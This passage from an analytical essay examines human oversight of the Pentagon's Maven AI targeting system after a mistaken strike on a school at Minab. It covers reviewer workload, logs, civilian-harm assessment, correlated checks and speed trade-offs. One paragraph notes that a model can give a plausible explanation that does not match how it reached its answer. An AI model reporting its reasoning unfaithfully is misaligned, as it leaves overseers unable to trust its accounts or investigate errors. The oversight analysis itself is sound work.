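Faas and colleagues' exam-marking workshops give some support for such limits, but they did not compare workloads, so the results can't show how many targets are too many. Participants wanted a clear role, an understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues cite an argument that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the motivation to do the job well. Limiting workload helps with fatigue but does not give an officer the authority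 to reject a recommendation.

Commanders can check whether reviewers are still alert by planting targets with known errors among the AI's recommendations. Airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a targeting system, the planted targets would need a reliable block to keep them from becoming fire orders.

### Logs, harm assessment and corrections

After a mistaken strike, investigators need to reconstruct what the officer saw. A useful log would include the recommendation as displayed, the alternatives, the age of the evidence, what the officer opened and for how long, and the final decision. Software can record most of this without taking the officer's time. With such a log, investigators could have determined whether AI was involved in the 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq.

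Investigators also need to know which version of the system was running. Lugo and Davis found that Pentagon guidance does not clearly require a record linking each release to its data, model and settings. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell a software attack from corrupted training data, and engineers may be unable to restore a version that worked. Rosen and Anderson-Samways specify that records of a model's reasoning should be "faithful", since a model can give a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer.

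A log can't show whether the target was the right one, so someone has to investigate the harm. The Pentagon has cut back this work. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon also stopped developing a database of civilian harm. According to Defense One (2026), Central Command had said it needed at least nine civilian-protection staff but was left with one.

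In May, Cooper told the Senate that Minab was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Cooper also said in May that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. If engineers used the official record to evaluate Maven, they could count many mistaken strikes as successes.

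When investigators find a wrong entry, someone has to correct it everywhere it appears. The analyst's 2019 note about the school never reached the target database. One solution would be to suspend a target from the moment an analyst questions it until the entry's owner accepts or rejects the correction. In a July 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's databases could exchange information properly and whether the department had enough targeting staff, training and safeguards for a large campaign.

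In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Stopping every strike could leave troops exposed, so a narrower pause would be easier to accept. After Minab, for example, commanders could have stopped attacking buildings whose targeting records nobody had updated, while continuing to strike launchers they could see on live video.

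### Central Command's changes after Minab

On 26 May Cooper sent his forces a memo calling the protection of civilian life "paramount", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). More practical changes became public in September. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven.

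The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. The Yeshiva World does not report how many errors these changes have caught.

These checks address the right problem, but their value depends on whether they fail in the same cases as the earlier ones. The chance that an error gets past two checks is:

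P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Central Command could measure how often two checks miss the same errors by planting 200 known errors in a copy of the database. Suppose each check misses 50 of them. If the checks are independent, about 12 or 13 errors should get past both. If 45 get past both, the second check catches only five of the 50 that the first missed.

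A recent satellite image or a school's website can reveal an error in a target's database entry. A second model reading the same entry is unlikely to add much, because it may also accept the word "barracks". Central Command's use of public information could have exposed the Minab error, whereas searching the old entry for contradictions might have found none. Public sources can also be wrong, and an enemy could list a command post as a school, so a conflict between sources should send the target to an analyst rather than remove it automatically.

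Independent evidence may become harder to find as Maven grows. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. Having everything in one place makes comparison quicker, but two checks that look separate on the screen may use the same record.

People may also check less once they know the software is checking. Suppose analysts working alone catch 60% of wrong entries, and the new software catches 70%. If the analysts still catch 60% of what the software misses, the total rises to 88%. If they check less carefully and catch only 10% of what it misses, the total is 73%, and more than half of the improvement is lost. Before Minab, some Central Command staff had assumed that Maven would flag old intelligence.

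Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. The restriction is sensible, because a mistaken automatic correction could spread widely. But it means a person has to act on each flag, or the wrong entry will remain for anyone who uses the database without Maven.

### Why resupply and strikes need different checks

Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong and a 15-minute check catches 80% of the mistakes. Checking 1,000 recommendations takes 250 hours and prevents 16 errors. If these are misdirected deliveries that would each waste six hours of a driver's time, the checks use 250 hours to save 96. If they are strikes on the wrong building, preventing each one takes less than 16 hours of staff time, which is very little compared with the harm avoided.

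The right amount of checking depends on whether people can undo a mistake, how long they have and how much harm it would do.

| Recommendation | Can people undo a mistake? | Time available | Possible harm | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine ammunition delivery | Usually, by redirecting the truck | Hours or days | Wasted trips and delays | Automatic limits, with a person checking unusual orders |
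| Moving a unit's last reserve of shells | Only if there is time to bring it back | Hours | Soldiers run out during an attack | A commander compares the options |
| Strike on a fixed building | No | Often days | Many civilian deaths | New images, a second source and two reviewers |
| Strike on a launcher about to fire | No | Minutes | Deaths from the strike or from the launcher | Live video and the no-strike list |
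| Shooting down an apparent missile | No | Seconds | Destroying a friendly aircraft, or letting a real missile through | Rules and tests prepared in advance, and a way for the crew to stop the launch |

A delivery can deserve more attention than its category suggests. Maven handles both supplies and targets, so designers should make the approval screens for supplies look and work differently from those for targets. Otherwise, an officer who has spent the morning quickly approving truck movements may approve a strike just as quickly.

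### The cost in speed

Armed forces buy these systems to act faster, so one objection to checks is that each one adds delay. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports Cooper saying that AI could do in seconds work that took hours or even days. A 15-minute review is useless if a launcher will leave in ten minutes, and that launcher may later kill people. People also can't check everything. CSIS cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day's images from one company's satellites in 2022.

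Supporters of more checking can reply that software frees time for it. Cukor estimated that before Maven, analysts had about 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour shift and spent the rest gathering data. Halving the time spent gathering data would free almost five hours. Spending a tenth of that on review would bring the total time for analysis and review to about 47 minutes.

Software can also speed up the checks. The Intercept reports that an AI assistant cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. At that rate, a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes. The Intercept does not report whether the faster assessments were as accurate.

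The war with Iran suggests that commanders will not automatically spend the time AI saves on review. Feldstein told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. In March, Defense One (2026) concluded from the school strike that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps. Limiting the number of targets per reviewer would reserve some of that time for checking, if commanders kept to the limit when in a hurry.

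Commanders can also save their fastest procedures for targets that are about to move or fire. If a third of the 1,000 targets on the first day had been buildings that could be struck later, reviewers would have had 50% more time for each of the others. Delaying those strikes would have sacrificed some surprise, because people and equipment could have left the buildings overnight.
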